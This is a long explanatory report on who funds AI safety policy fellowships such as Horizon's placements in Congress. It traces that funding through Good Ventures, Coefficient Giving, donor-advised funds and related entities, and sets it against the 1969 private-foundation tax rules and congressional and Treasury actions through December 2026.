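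| Who employs a fellow? | Horizon's website names its fellows and where they work | Very little |
| Who funds Horizon? | Open Philanthropy's first grant, and gifts from foundations that list them in tax returns | The names behind donor-advised gifts, and each donor's share of the budget |
| What does Coefficient Giving fund? | The grants it publishes, and Good Ventures' tax returns | Grants that it does not publish and that another body pays |
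| Who pays for political campaigns on AI? | Donors to super PACs | Donors to nonprofits that campaign or give to super PACs |

Tax returns are a useful check because the funder does not decide what goes into them. Good Ventures' 2023 gifts to Horizon became public even though Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not say how much it was spending on the fellows.

However, the returns come out slowly, and the newest figures for Good Ventures are more than two years old. A fellow can arrive, help with a bill and leave before the public can see the payment. The returns also cover only what Good Ventures itself paid, so they can't be used to check whether Coefficient Giving's own list is complete. Its list of contributors is incomplete because it includes only those who agree to be named. The couple have also refused to name the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares.

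Money given through donor-advised funds is harder to trace. A donor gives money to a charity that manages many such accounts, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The charity then makes the grant in its own name. The Washington Examiner reported that one such charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, had given Horizon millions of dollars. The foundation's tax return can show that it made a grant, but not which account holder recommended it. The donors might be people with no interest in AI policy or employees of AI companies.

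This is the closest present-day equivalent of the Rabb Foundation, a real charity that stands between a donor and a recipient. It is legal, and people use it for many innocent reasons, including modesty and convenience, but it hides the source of the money from the public just as the Rabb Foundation did. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it without a list of names and amounts.

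US tax law still divides donor information much as the 1957 form did. Private foundations must publish the names of their large donors. A charity with many donors, such as Horizon, reports its large donors to the tax authorities but may remove their names from the public copy. A political nonprofit can usually keep its donors' names private too. Anthropic was at first the only disclosed donor to Public First's nonprofit arm, but the group may have had others.

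The offices that host fellows can best tell voters who pays the fellows, but they have been less forthcoming than Horizon. Horizon's profiles say that one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls" and that another, at the Commerce Department, researched them. These controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, and many effective altruists favour them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip exports in August 2025. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

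### A proposal kept off the internet

Jeff Alstott's request to keep his licensing plan off the public internet is the best evidence of deliberate concealment in the AI case. The plan would have used licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. But Alstott wanted to keep his advice private, not the source of any money, and Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND were public.

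RAND's explanation that the plan was not yet final is believable. Alstott stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and an author may reasonably not want strangers to quote a draft as his employer's view. But he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and once a plan is ready to influence people who write laws, the public should be able to criticise it. A small technology company that would have needed a licence could not object, because it did not know the plan existed.

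Still, Alstott sent it to members of the rival Omidyar Network, which someone running a secret campaign would be unlikely to do. Companies and advocacy groups also send unpublished drafts to Congress, so the objection applies to many others in Washington.

### Different remedies for different kinds of secrecy

Katzenbach's committee banned the CIA's secret grants instead of just asking for disclosure, because a spy agency's payments lose their purpose once people know of them. A ban was also practical because the president could give the agency orders. Catching violations is harder. Patman learned about Kaplan from a tax official, and *Ramparts* learned about the students from Wood. Exposing secret money therefore requires both investigators with legal powers and protection for people like Wood.

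Most of the money behind the AI fellowships is public but easy to miss, so a ban on secret payments would affect little of it. A more useful rule would make the information easy to see. A Senate office could list its fellows on its website with each one's employer and that employer's largest donors, and fellows could give the same details when they meet outsiders. This would cost almost nothing and is what Skaggs asked for, but it would not satisfy Tim Stretton, who objects to the payments themselves.

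Donor-advised gifts need a stronger rule than labelling, because an office cannot name a donor it does not know. Congress could require any organisation that pays people to work in congressional offices to name everyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget, including donors who give through an intermediary. An organisation could still keep such a donor anonymous, but then it could not place fellows in Congress.

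Donors to unpopular causes may have good reason to fear retaliation if their names are disclosed, and after the administration's attacks of September 2026, a donor to AI safety could plausibly claim to be one of them. That is a strong argument against publishing the name of everyone who gives to a charity, but a much weaker one against naming someone who pays a large part of the salaries of people who help to write federal law.

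Disclosing donors would not have revealed Alstott's plan. When offices introduce a bill, they could reveal such plans by publishing the outside proposals they used. Staffers could still receive candid advice in private, and the public would see the advice they used while there was time to debate it.

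## Which rules came out of the 1969 tax law, and do they bind today's funders?

Wright Patman found the CIA's dummy foundations by accident while he was looking for tax abuses. He mainly objected to rich families using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their companies, and his campaign helped bring about the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The act's rules still bind Good Ventures because it is a private foundation, but most of them do not apply to the other legal entities through which Coefficient Giving works.

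### Giving a company away and keeping control of it

In the 1950s the owner of a family business could set up a foundation, give it shares each year and deduct the gifts from taxable income. When the owner died, the shares escaped estate tax, but the children still controlled them through their seats on the foundation's board. The law forbade only "unreasonable" hoarding of income, so a foundation whose shares paid no dividend could go for years without giving anything to charity. In 1960 *Business Week* wrote that the real motive behind most private foundations was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)". Thomas Troyer, a tax lawyer who later worked on the problem at the Treasury, quotes this line in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000).

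Patman published his first two reports on foundations in 1962 and 1963, and few of his colleagues took much notice. Troyer recalls that much of Congress "cordially detested" him. When Treasury officials drafted a report crediting him generously, a senior congressional aide warned that his name would ruin its chances, so they cut the credit to one footnote in tiny print. They also found much of his data unreliable. But according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*, Patman had pushed the Treasury into investigating and embarrassed the tax authorities into enforcing the existing law.

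The Treasury Department sent its report to Congress in February 1965. Its staff had surveyed about 1,300 foundations, including every one with at least $10 million. The staff cleared most of them and rejected Patman's claim that foundations had too much power over the economy. But they found 213 cases in which a foundation owned 20% or more of a business, and in about half of these the foundation had received no income from the business that year. Where the foundation owned at least half the business, it had received no income in over 70% of cases. One foundation controlled 26 companies, and its holdings included a big-city newspaper, several banks and three large hotels.

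The Treasury proposed to ban deals between foundations and their donors, make foundations pay out a minimum each year, and limit their ownership of businesses.

### Why Congress acted this time

The Walsh, Cox and Reece inquiries had mostly asked whether foundations were a bad influence on public life, and their members could not agree on what would prove it. The Treasury asked whether the shares that foundations held paid dividends, which anyone with the accounts could check. The earlier inquiries could only recommend laws, whereas the House Ways and Means Committee, which held the 1969 hearings, writes tax bills.

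The timing also helped, because early in 1969 the Treasury disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no income tax in 1967. The committee then began hearings on tax reform. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it gave the first week to foundations, with Patman as the first witness. HistPhil (2020), a site on the history of philanthropy, describes these hearings as front-page news and a public relations disaster for foundations.

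Many foundation witnesses hurt their own cause by denying that anything was seriously wrong, although the committee knew what the Treasury had found. Members also had reason to worry that foundation money could be used against them in elections. Representative John Rooney of New York testified that an election opponent had made political speeches at church gatherings and then handed the minister a cheque from a foundation the opponent controlled.

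### The Ford grants and McGeorge Bundy

In 1967 the Ford Foundation's president was McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. That year Ford gave the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, $175,000 for work in Cleveland that included a voter registration drive, according to the Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election*. The group registered voters in largely Black districts during a close mayoral race. Carl Stokes won and became the city's first Black mayor.

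After Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination in June 1968, the Ford Foundation gave his former aides travel and study awards. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, puts the total at just over $131,000 for six aides, but Bundy testified that there were eight.

Bundy made a bad impression on the Ways and Means Committee. Troyer, who also testified, thought that Bundy was "smarter and more articulate than most people" and that he did little to hide it. By the end of the day, some members were openly annoyed. The Capital Research Center reports that Alan Pifer, who ran the Carnegie Corporation, later blamed Bundy's arrogance for the scrutiny of foundations.

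Bundy was more contrite in June, at a Senate Finance Committee hearing published as *Improper Payments by Private Foundations to Government Officials* (1969). He said that the awards to Kennedy's aides had been unwise and that he regretted them, but that he had acted from sympathy, not political agreement. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president, was unmoved. He said he had seen Senator Eugene McCarthy's supporters in Chicago "not only brokenhearted but broken-nosed", and asked whether the Ford Foundation had sent them around the world too.

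The hearing was about a bill that Senator John Williams of Delaware introduced in May 1969, the month Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court over money from a financier's foundation. The bill would have ended the tax exemption of any foundation that paid or hired a government official, or anyone who had left office within the past two years. The official would have owed tax at 100% on the money.

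Bundy agreed that foundations should not have officials on their payrolls. He objected to the two-year rule because universities, companies and law firms could still hire the same people. Williams answered that foundations naturally choose people who share their politics, and could keep them in reserve until the next friendly administration. Critics of the AI network have a similar worry about people such as Jason Matheny, who moved between Open Philanthropy's grantees and the White House.

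Bundy also asked where influence on government begins. Ford's trustees thought population growth was a very important problem, had committed tens of millions of dollars to it and often consulted officials about it. Williams did not object to that. He said he could work with Ford on the subject as a senator, but that under his bill "you couldn't put me on your payroll". Tim Stretton makes almost the same distinction between working with officials and paying them when he writes about AI.

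When Bundy remarked that the bill did not cover the staff of senators and representatives, Williams rewrote it to cover anyone in the House or Senate who earned $15,000 or more. That wording went into the 1969 act, and Congress has never raised the figure.

The historian Stanley Katz sees the act as a backlash against the Ford Foundation, according to the Capital Research Center. Troyer thinks this is largely a myth. He has an interest in the question because he helped draft the Treasury report, but the dates support him on the financial rules. The House had passed a ban on deals with donors and a tax on hoarded income in 1950, long before Bundy joined Ford. Ford's grants better explain the restrictions on what foundations may fund.

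### The rules and their present rates

| Section of the tax code | Rule for a private foundation | Rate today |
|---|---|---|
| 4940 | It pays tax on its net investment income. | 1.39% |
| 4941 | It may not trade with its donors, its managers or their families, or pay government officials. | 10% of the sum involved for each year, charged to the person who dealt with the foundation |
| 4942 | It must pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year. | 30% of any shortfall |
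| 4943 | It and its insiders together may not own more than 20% of a company's voting shares. | 10% of the value of the excess |
| 4945 | It may not lobby or try to influence elections, and it needs approved procedures for travel and study grants to individuals. | 20% of the money spent |

All but the first of these are penalties, and they rise to 100% or 200% if nobody corrects the breach. Several have exceptions. For example, a foundation may pay its managers reasonable salaries and may own a larger share of a company that outsiders control.

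In section 4941, "government official" means elected politicians, presidential appointees, senior civil servants and the congressional staff whom Williams added. A foundation may still pay for an official's modest travel within the United States, award an official certain prizes, or agree to hire one who will leave the government within 90 days. An official who knowingly takes a forbidden payment owes the 10% tax, rather than the 100% that Williams wanted.

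Section 4945 still restricts the kinds of grants that prompted it. A foundation can make awards like those to Kennedy's aides only if the tax authorities have approved its selection method in advance as objective. It can pay for voter registration only through a nonpartisan group that works in at least five states and over more than one election, so a grant for a drive in Cleveland alone would break the rule.

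The 1969 payout rule required a foundation to spend all its income or 6% of its assets, whichever was more, and Congress later set the minimum at 5% of assets. Good Ventures spent 4.8% of its year-end assets in 2023–24, but this doesn't show that it broke the rule, which uses average asset values over the year and gives a foundation until the end of the following year to pay. According to ProPublica, Good Ventures also took in $1.51 billion that year, which would have raised its year-end assets.

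Congress rejected several harsher ideas. The House had passed a 7.5% tax on investment income, but the final act set it at 4%. The act also left out a Treasury proposal to limit donors and their relatives to a quarter of the seats on a foundation's board after 25 years.

Patman and Gore wanted to close foundations after 25 years. Gore got the Finance Committee to accept a compromise that would have ended their tax privileges after 40 years. The full Senate rejected it 69 to 15, at a time when foundations were about as unpopular as they have ever been. Under the 25-year limit, Good Ventures would have had to close by 2036.

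### Where the funder's money sits

Good Ventures files a *Return of Private Foundation* each year as the Good Ventures Foundation and must follow all of these rules. But Good Ventures had no employees before the change of name, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies besides Good Ventures that award the grants the organisation's staff recommend, including a public charity, donor-advised funds and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. The Action Fund is a "social welfare organization", a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. The staff who recommend grants mostly work for a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form with no charitable status. Its managers are Tuna, Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell.

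In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained why the organisation chose to be an LLC. A private foundation could have offered donors a tax deduction for its running costs, but its staff would have had less freedom to explore investments and gifts to non-charities. He could imagine recommending support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. He still expected to send most of the money to charities, and to keep publishing information about grants even though the LLC would no longer file a nonprofit's tax forms.

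Other rich donors have done the same. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *John and Laura Arnold Join Other Billionaires* (2019) describes a Texas couple who combined a foundation of nearly $2 billion with an LLC, a donor-advised fund and an advocacy group. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose an LLC for the fund that will hold 5% of its shares so that the fund can switch between different forms of giving. The company has voluntarily promised that the fund will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving, a restriction that would be mandatory for a private foundation.

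These are the positions of the four kinds of body under the tax rules:

| Activity | Good Ventures | Public charity | Advocacy affiliate | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a senior official or congressional aide | Not directly | No ban in section 4941 | No ban in section 4941 | No ban in section 4941 |
| Owning part of a company | Up to 20%, counting insiders' shares | Usually no limit | No limit | No limit |
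| Paying out a yearly minimum | About 5% | None | None | None |
| Lobbying Congress | No | Within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Supporting candidates | No | No | Yes, if it is not the main activity | Yes |

All four must still follow other laws. They may not pay a federal agency's employee for government work unless an exception to the ban on outside salaries applies, and they must comply with campaign finance law.

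### A grant for the fellows' salaries

Section 4941 matters here because Good Ventures gave money to Horizon. If the foundation itself paid a Senate aide's salary, it would probably break the rule, although the statute is unclear about an aide whom the Senate does not pay. Many fellows in federal agencies are too junior to count as officials, and fellows at think tanks are not in the government.

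Paying Horizon is different because the Treasury's regulations let a foundation give to an independent organisation that then pays officials, even if the foundation expects this to happen. The foundation must not control the organisation, earmark the grant for a named official or have any agreement that lets it cause an official to be chosen. If Open Philanthropy plays no part in choosing the fellows, as it told Politico, the grants are lawful. Outsiders would need to see the grant agreements to be sure.

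The Treasury regulations therefore depend on who picks the official. Stretton's complaint is about who pays, so a donor can comply fully with them and still do what he objects to.

A less obvious rule gives Horizon a reason to find other donors. After its first five years, an organisation like Horizon must normally get about a third of its support from the public to remain a public charity. Gifts from one foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity that depended almost entirely on Good Ventures could therefore become a private foundation itself, and then it could not safely pay congressional aides. Gifts through donor-advised funds generally count in full, whoever the original donor is, so they can help a charity pass the test, though this defeats part of the test's purpose.

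Coefficient's public charity, its Action Fund or its LLC could give to Horizon without meeting any of the conditions in section 4941. The LLC could also pay a Senate fellow directly if the Senate's ethics rules allowed it.

### Holding Anthropic shares

At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reports, a 20% holding in Anthropic would have been worth $300 billion. The law also exempts a foundation's holding of up to 2%, which would have been worth $30 billion. The couple's shares are worth $7.7 billion by an unconfirmed estimate, or only about 0.5% of the company. They would be within the limit if Good Ventures owned them. The same would be true of a donor-advised fund, because those funds have been subject to the same limit since 2006.

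The payout rule could matter much more. A private foundation with $5 billion of Anthropic shares would have to give away roughly $250 million a year because of them, even if the shares paid no dividend, while a public charity or an advocacy group could keep the same shares without having to give anything away.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applies because the nonprofit that received the couple's shares is still unnamed. Anthropic was not yet listed in early 2025, and donors who give unlisted shares to an ordinary private foundation can usually deduct only what they paid for them, while donors to a public charity can deduct the full value. The couple therefore had a tax reason not to give the shares to Good Ventures, but they may have had other priorities.

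If a private foundation holds the shares, section 4941 prohibits it from selling them back to Moskovitz, even at a fair price, but does not prevent it from funding research on Anthropic or its rivals. Anthropic would count as an insider only if the foundation's insiders owned more than 35% of the company.

### Funding a think tank that proposes laws

Section 4945 bars Good Ventures from paying for lobbying, which tax law defines narrowly as trying to influence legislation. Advice to an agency about a regulation, or to the White House about an executive order, does not count, so a foundation may pay for it without limit.

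A foundation may also pay for nonpartisan research that ends by recommending a law, if the authors present the facts fully and fairly and do not distribute the research only to people on one side. Experts may advise a committee that makes a written request for their help. Even Senate testimony in which RAND's staff argue for licences could fit these exceptions.

Jeff Alstott's unpublished licensing plan is a harder case, because sending congressional staff a plan that argues for a particular law could count as lobbying. If it did, RAND would be responsible before its funder. Public charities may do some lobbying, up to $1 million a year for large ones that choose the tax code's fixed formula. A foundation that gives such a charity general support, without earmarking the money for lobbying, is not liable for what the charity later says to Congress.

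So a private foundation can still influence legislation under the rule, but only indirectly. The rule pushes its money towards research and experts rather than advertisements that tell voters to call their senator. The Action Fund could pay for such advertisements as well.

### The donors' own political giving

The 1969 act bars Good Ventures from spending anything "to influence the outcome of any specific public election", in the words Philanthropy Daily quotes from the law, but lets its founders spend their own money on elections as other citizens do. Jacobine reproduces a description of one founder, Moskovitz, as one of the country's biggest Democratic donors.

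There is a good reason the 1969 rules cover foundations but not personal gifts to candidates. Gore complained that Bundy was using "wealth that has escaped taxation" to reward people of his own choosing, and a donor who gives to a candidate gets no deduction. But the candidate benefits just as much from taxed money. A donor can also fund research through a foundation, lobby for the conclusions through an advocacy group and give personally to the politicians who will vote on them, and the 1969 rules cover only the research funding.

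### What the act settled and what it left open

The act largely settled the dispute about families who used charities to enrich themselves or keep control of a business. Tax officials audited foundations heavily in the 1970s and 1980s and found that most obeyed the new rules, according to Troyer. The act would also have covered the worst part of the Rockefeller case, Mackenzie King's advice to the family while he was on a foundation salary. Today the tax authorities could treat that as using the foundation's money to benefit its insiders.

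Nothing known about Moskovitz fits that description. The act does not address the objection to his shares, which is that a funder may favour ideas that suit its investments. It also does not address the Reece Committee's complaint that large funders decide what scholars study.

Congress only partly settled the worry about officials, because it regulated just one type of donor, the private foundation. Troyer defends this choice on the grounds that a public charity usually has independent trustees and several donors, any of whom may notice an abuse, while one family can run a private foundation with nobody watching. An LLC with the two main donors among its four managers has no more outside supervision than a family foundation. But the donors gave up the tax deduction for its costs, so the public has less of a claim on it.

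A stricter section 4941 would therefore do little about the AI fellowships. If Congress barred private foundations from paying for congressional staff, even through independent groups, the same donors could pay through the LLC or the Action Fund. A rule limiting whose money a Senate office may accept would be much harder to avoid.

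## Official action against AI safety funders up to December 2026

By early December 2026 no congressional committee had opened an investigation of Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or Horizon, and no subpoena, hearing or lawsuit aimed at them had become public. Members of Congress had written two letters, one in 2023 and one in 2024, about organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. A secret audit is harder to rule out because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is not allowed to say whom it is auditing. Outsiders would probably learn of an audit of Good Ventures only if the foundation announced it or challenged the result in court.

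Nobody in government is known to have subpoenaed today's AI safety funders. A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents, and normally only the party that controls a congressional committee can issue one. Any member of Congress can write a letter, but a private organisation can ignore it. Walsh needed subpoenas to get Rockefeller's correspondence.

### The letter about NIST and RAND

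On 14 December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute under an executive order that President Biden had signed in October. Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). The letter was part of the committee's ordinary oversight of NIST and had no legal force.

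Members of Congress were worried about how NIST would choose the researchers it paid. A committee spokeswoman said in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST had told congressional staff on 2 November about planned AI safety grants to two outside groups. NIST had apparently held no competition and published no notice. It later made no mention of the plans at a public session on 17 November or a congressional staff briefing on 11 December. The think tank in the headline was RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

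The letter also complained that AI safety researchers often relied on one another's work and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as research that had not gone through academic peer review. This resembles the complaint that a few funders have built a closed field, but this one came from both parties and concerned public money.

NIST told journalists that it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. No hearing or subpoena about the grants seems to have followed. In February 2024, three of the six signers asked for an extra $10 million for the same institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They evidently wanted the government to study AI safety, but with open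 competition for the grants.

The Science Committee had hosted a Horizon fellow. One letter cannot show how much influence fellows have, but it counts against the idea that a fellow can stop a host from criticising the funder's field.

### Ted Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent the second letter on 21 November 2024. He wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to disclose it.

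According to the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, GovAI's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on federal AI policy and spoken at one of the Senate's closed forums on AI. GovAI was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz noted that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain and that its American branch had only a "virtual office".

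Cruz's legal argument was plausible, because the act covers private foreign organisations as well as governments. GovAI might have claimed the exemption for academic work, but Cruz cited Justice Department advice that any political activity would forfeit it. He was less accurate in describing GovAI, writing that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" and that people who worry about AI safety have in mind disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. Those concerns are closer to Deborah Raji's than to those of GovAI, which works largely on the dangers of advanced AI.

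In its press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, the Senate Commerce Committee presented the letter as a call for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter, Cruz asked for three sets of documents by 12 December, including any correspondence with GovAI about registration, and did not mention Open Philanthropy. His objection was to GovAI's nationality and would not have applied to an American donor with the same grantees in Washington.

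GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, and no public reply to Cruz has been found. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him far more power to pursue the matter, but he does not appear to have used that power against GovAI.

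His committee did write to a different kind of AI group that April, the Future of Privacy Forum. It asked how the forum had used federal research grants and accused it of hiding its work in support of Biden's executive order on AI. The committee also objected to the forum's efforts to bring diversity and equity into AI policy, work that places the forum on the "present harms" side of the argument.

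### The fellows that a House committee did question

These letters appear in *Congressional Investigations*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's list of selected congressional inquiries into American nonprofits. None of its entries from 2023 to mid-May 2026 names Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Horizon. The list is incomplete, but it includes letters from individual members of Congress, so a serious inquiry into any of the three would probably be on it.

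One case closely resembles Tim Stretton's complaint about the AI fellowships. In July 2025 the House Oversight Committee wrote to a centre at New York University that places fellows in the offices of state attorneys general to work on energy and the environment. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helps fund the centre. The committee asked about the placements and the centre's dealings with the foundation, and sent the foundation a similar letter. It said the programme raised questions about "the independence of state governments", and noted that all the fellows worked for Democrats.

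The practice is much the same as Horizon's. The committee probably treated the two differently because Bloomberg's fellows helped Democrats sue energy companies, while Horizon's have worked for both parties and in Congress. A committee that investigated Horizon would have to ask colleagues in Congress why they had accepted its fellows' help.

### Pressure on other tax-exempt groups

AI safety funders have faced little official action compared with other nonprofits. ICNL (2025), in an analysis updated in October 2026, counted at least 43 separate congressional investigations of nonprofits in 2023 and 2024, and at least 85 in the following two years, when Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate. The investigations' main subjects included immigration, Palestinian causes, climate litigation, elections and ties to China.

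In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-leaning nonprofit, about a programme that allegedly paid people to promote Democratic messages online without revealing who funded it. The same month the committee set up a six-month task force on "institutional abuses", whose mandate covered politically connected nonprofits, according to PANO's *Congressional Task Force Takes Aim at Nonprofits*.

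The House Ways and Means Committee, which wrote the 1969 rules for foundations, has concentrated on Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing groups. In July 2026 the committee subpoenaed three of those groups, the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. It wrote to them again in October, according to an updated version of ICNL's list. Federal prosecutors are separately investigating Singham's network for alleged fraud and money laundering, according to the Office of Sen. Banks' *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026).

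Dorgan (2026) reports in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era 'witch hunt'* that two of the groups accused the committee of McCarthyism. Their dispute also involves a precedent from that era, *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court held that a House committee cannot punish a witness for refusing to answer unless it has made clear what it is investigating and how the question relates to it. In its letter with the subpoenas, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) answered that its purpose had always been to learn whether the rules on tax exemption take enough account of foreign influence. It cited a report that more than $22 million had reached the People's Forum through Singham's donor-advised fund.

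An inquiry into Horizon could pass the *Watkins* test fairly easily. A committee could say it was considering whether to extend the ban on outside salaries to congressional staff, or whether charities that pay officials should name their donors. It would find it harder to justify questions about what grantees believe, on which Reece's committee spent much of its effort.

At a Ways and Means hearing in February 2026, Republicans asked how to keep foreign groups out of American politics, and members of both parties were interested in redesigning Form 990, the yearly tax return that most nonprofits file (EY, *Ways and Means holds nonprofit hearing*, 2026). In July the committee took up bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign sources of money (Cohn, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*, 2026). Such a rule would not affect Moskovitz and Tuna, who are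 American, but it might affect AI safety groups that take money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, depending on which countries and donors it covered.

### Letters about money that slows AI

Several other requests in 2026 concerned funding for opposition to AI, so they bear more closely on the safety funders. On 21 July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) names Singham's network and no AI safety organisation. But they also ask whether "any organizations" that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Horizon fellows have worked on export controls, so an official who wanted to could read the request as covering groups that Coefficient Giving funds.

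The House Science Committee wrote to the Sierra Club, 350.org and other campaigners about Chinese influence over AI and energy policy, according to ICNL. In September the chairmen of the House Ways and Means Committee and the House committee on China urged the IRS to look into China-linked money behind opposition to data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign campaigns and "billionaire-backed activism" aimed at slowing AI, according to an advocacy group's press release in the Grant County Beat.

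That last phrase seems to refer to environmental groups that oppose data centres, because the research behind the request was about them, though it could easily describe Coefficient Giving as well. The officials who wrote these letters were looking for Chinese money and for people who block construction, and most AI safety funders have no link to either. No agency is known to have begun an inquiry into effective altruism's donors, even after the administration attacked the movement by name in September.

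### The Treasury's reported plan and section 7217

On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups. It named George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, along with "anti-corporate" and labour-aligned organisations, but no AI safety group. People close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were reportedly drawing up a "blueprint", and officials hoped to finish much of the work before the November elections.

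Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock responded on 2 September with a letter to Bessent and the head of the IRS (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They asked for the blueprint, the names of the officials behind it and the criteria for choosing organisations by 15 September. They also pointed out that Bessent had once been chief investment officer of Soros's fund. Both senators were in the minority and could not compel an answer, and no public reply is known.

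Their main legal argument rests on section 7217 of the tax code, which Congress passed in 1998 to stop presidents from using the IRS against their enemies. The section makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, the staff of their offices or cabinet-level officials other than the attorney general to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. A wilful violation is punishable by a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

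If a White House aide asked the IRS to audit Good Ventures because the administration dislikes effective altruism, the aide would break this law. The IRS could still audit the foundation if its own staff picked it through their normal procedures.

The section has gaps:

- It does not cover members of Congress. Patman's pressure on the tax authorities would be legal today, and so was a 2025 letter in which the chairman of Ways and Means asked the IRS to revoke the exemptions of nine named groups.
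- It covers Bessent but not most of his subordinates, unless they are passing on a request from him or from somebody else on the list.
- It protects a "particular taxpayer". An official could ask for closer checks on every foundation that pays for policy fellowships, say, and leave the IRS to discover how few of them there are.

Coefficient Giving's limited liability company is not tax-exempt, but Good Ventures, Horizon and the nonprofits that receive the grants are. A small research group would find it much harder than Good Ventures to survive losing its exemption.

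### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The best-known attempt to force AI safety groups to reveal their funding came from a company, OpenAI. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from becoming a more conventional business, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the change, including Encode AI and Tyler Johnston's Midas Project. It asked who funded them and whether Musk was involved.

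In an American civil case, a party's lawyer can subpoena an outsider without asking the judge. If the recipient objects, a judge decides whether the documents are relevant. OpenAI had some reason to subpoena Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued it was natural to wonder who was behind such a group. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

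Congress must at least claim that its questions will help it write laws, whereas OpenAI only had to show that its questions might help it win a lawsuit. The public also had no right to see what OpenAI learned. Even when a subpoena fails, a small nonprofit has to spend time on it and pay legal fees. Groups that criticise AI companies therefore have a reason to fear disclosure even if they aren't hiding a donor's influence.

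### After 3 January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control of the committees and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027. The House's unanswered subpoenas lapse with the old Congress, so the Singham inquiry will end unless Democrats revive it or prosecutors take it further. Republicans can still send letters, as Cruz did in 2024 when his party was in the minority.

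Democrats' published plans suggest they will investigate companies and the administration. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups lawmakers' statements under headings such as AI companies, Nvidia, data centres and ties between the White House and industry, but has no heading for nonprofits or AI safety funders. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and several Republicans also want answers about Nvidia's chip exports. Many effective altruists would welcome congressional attention to export controls.

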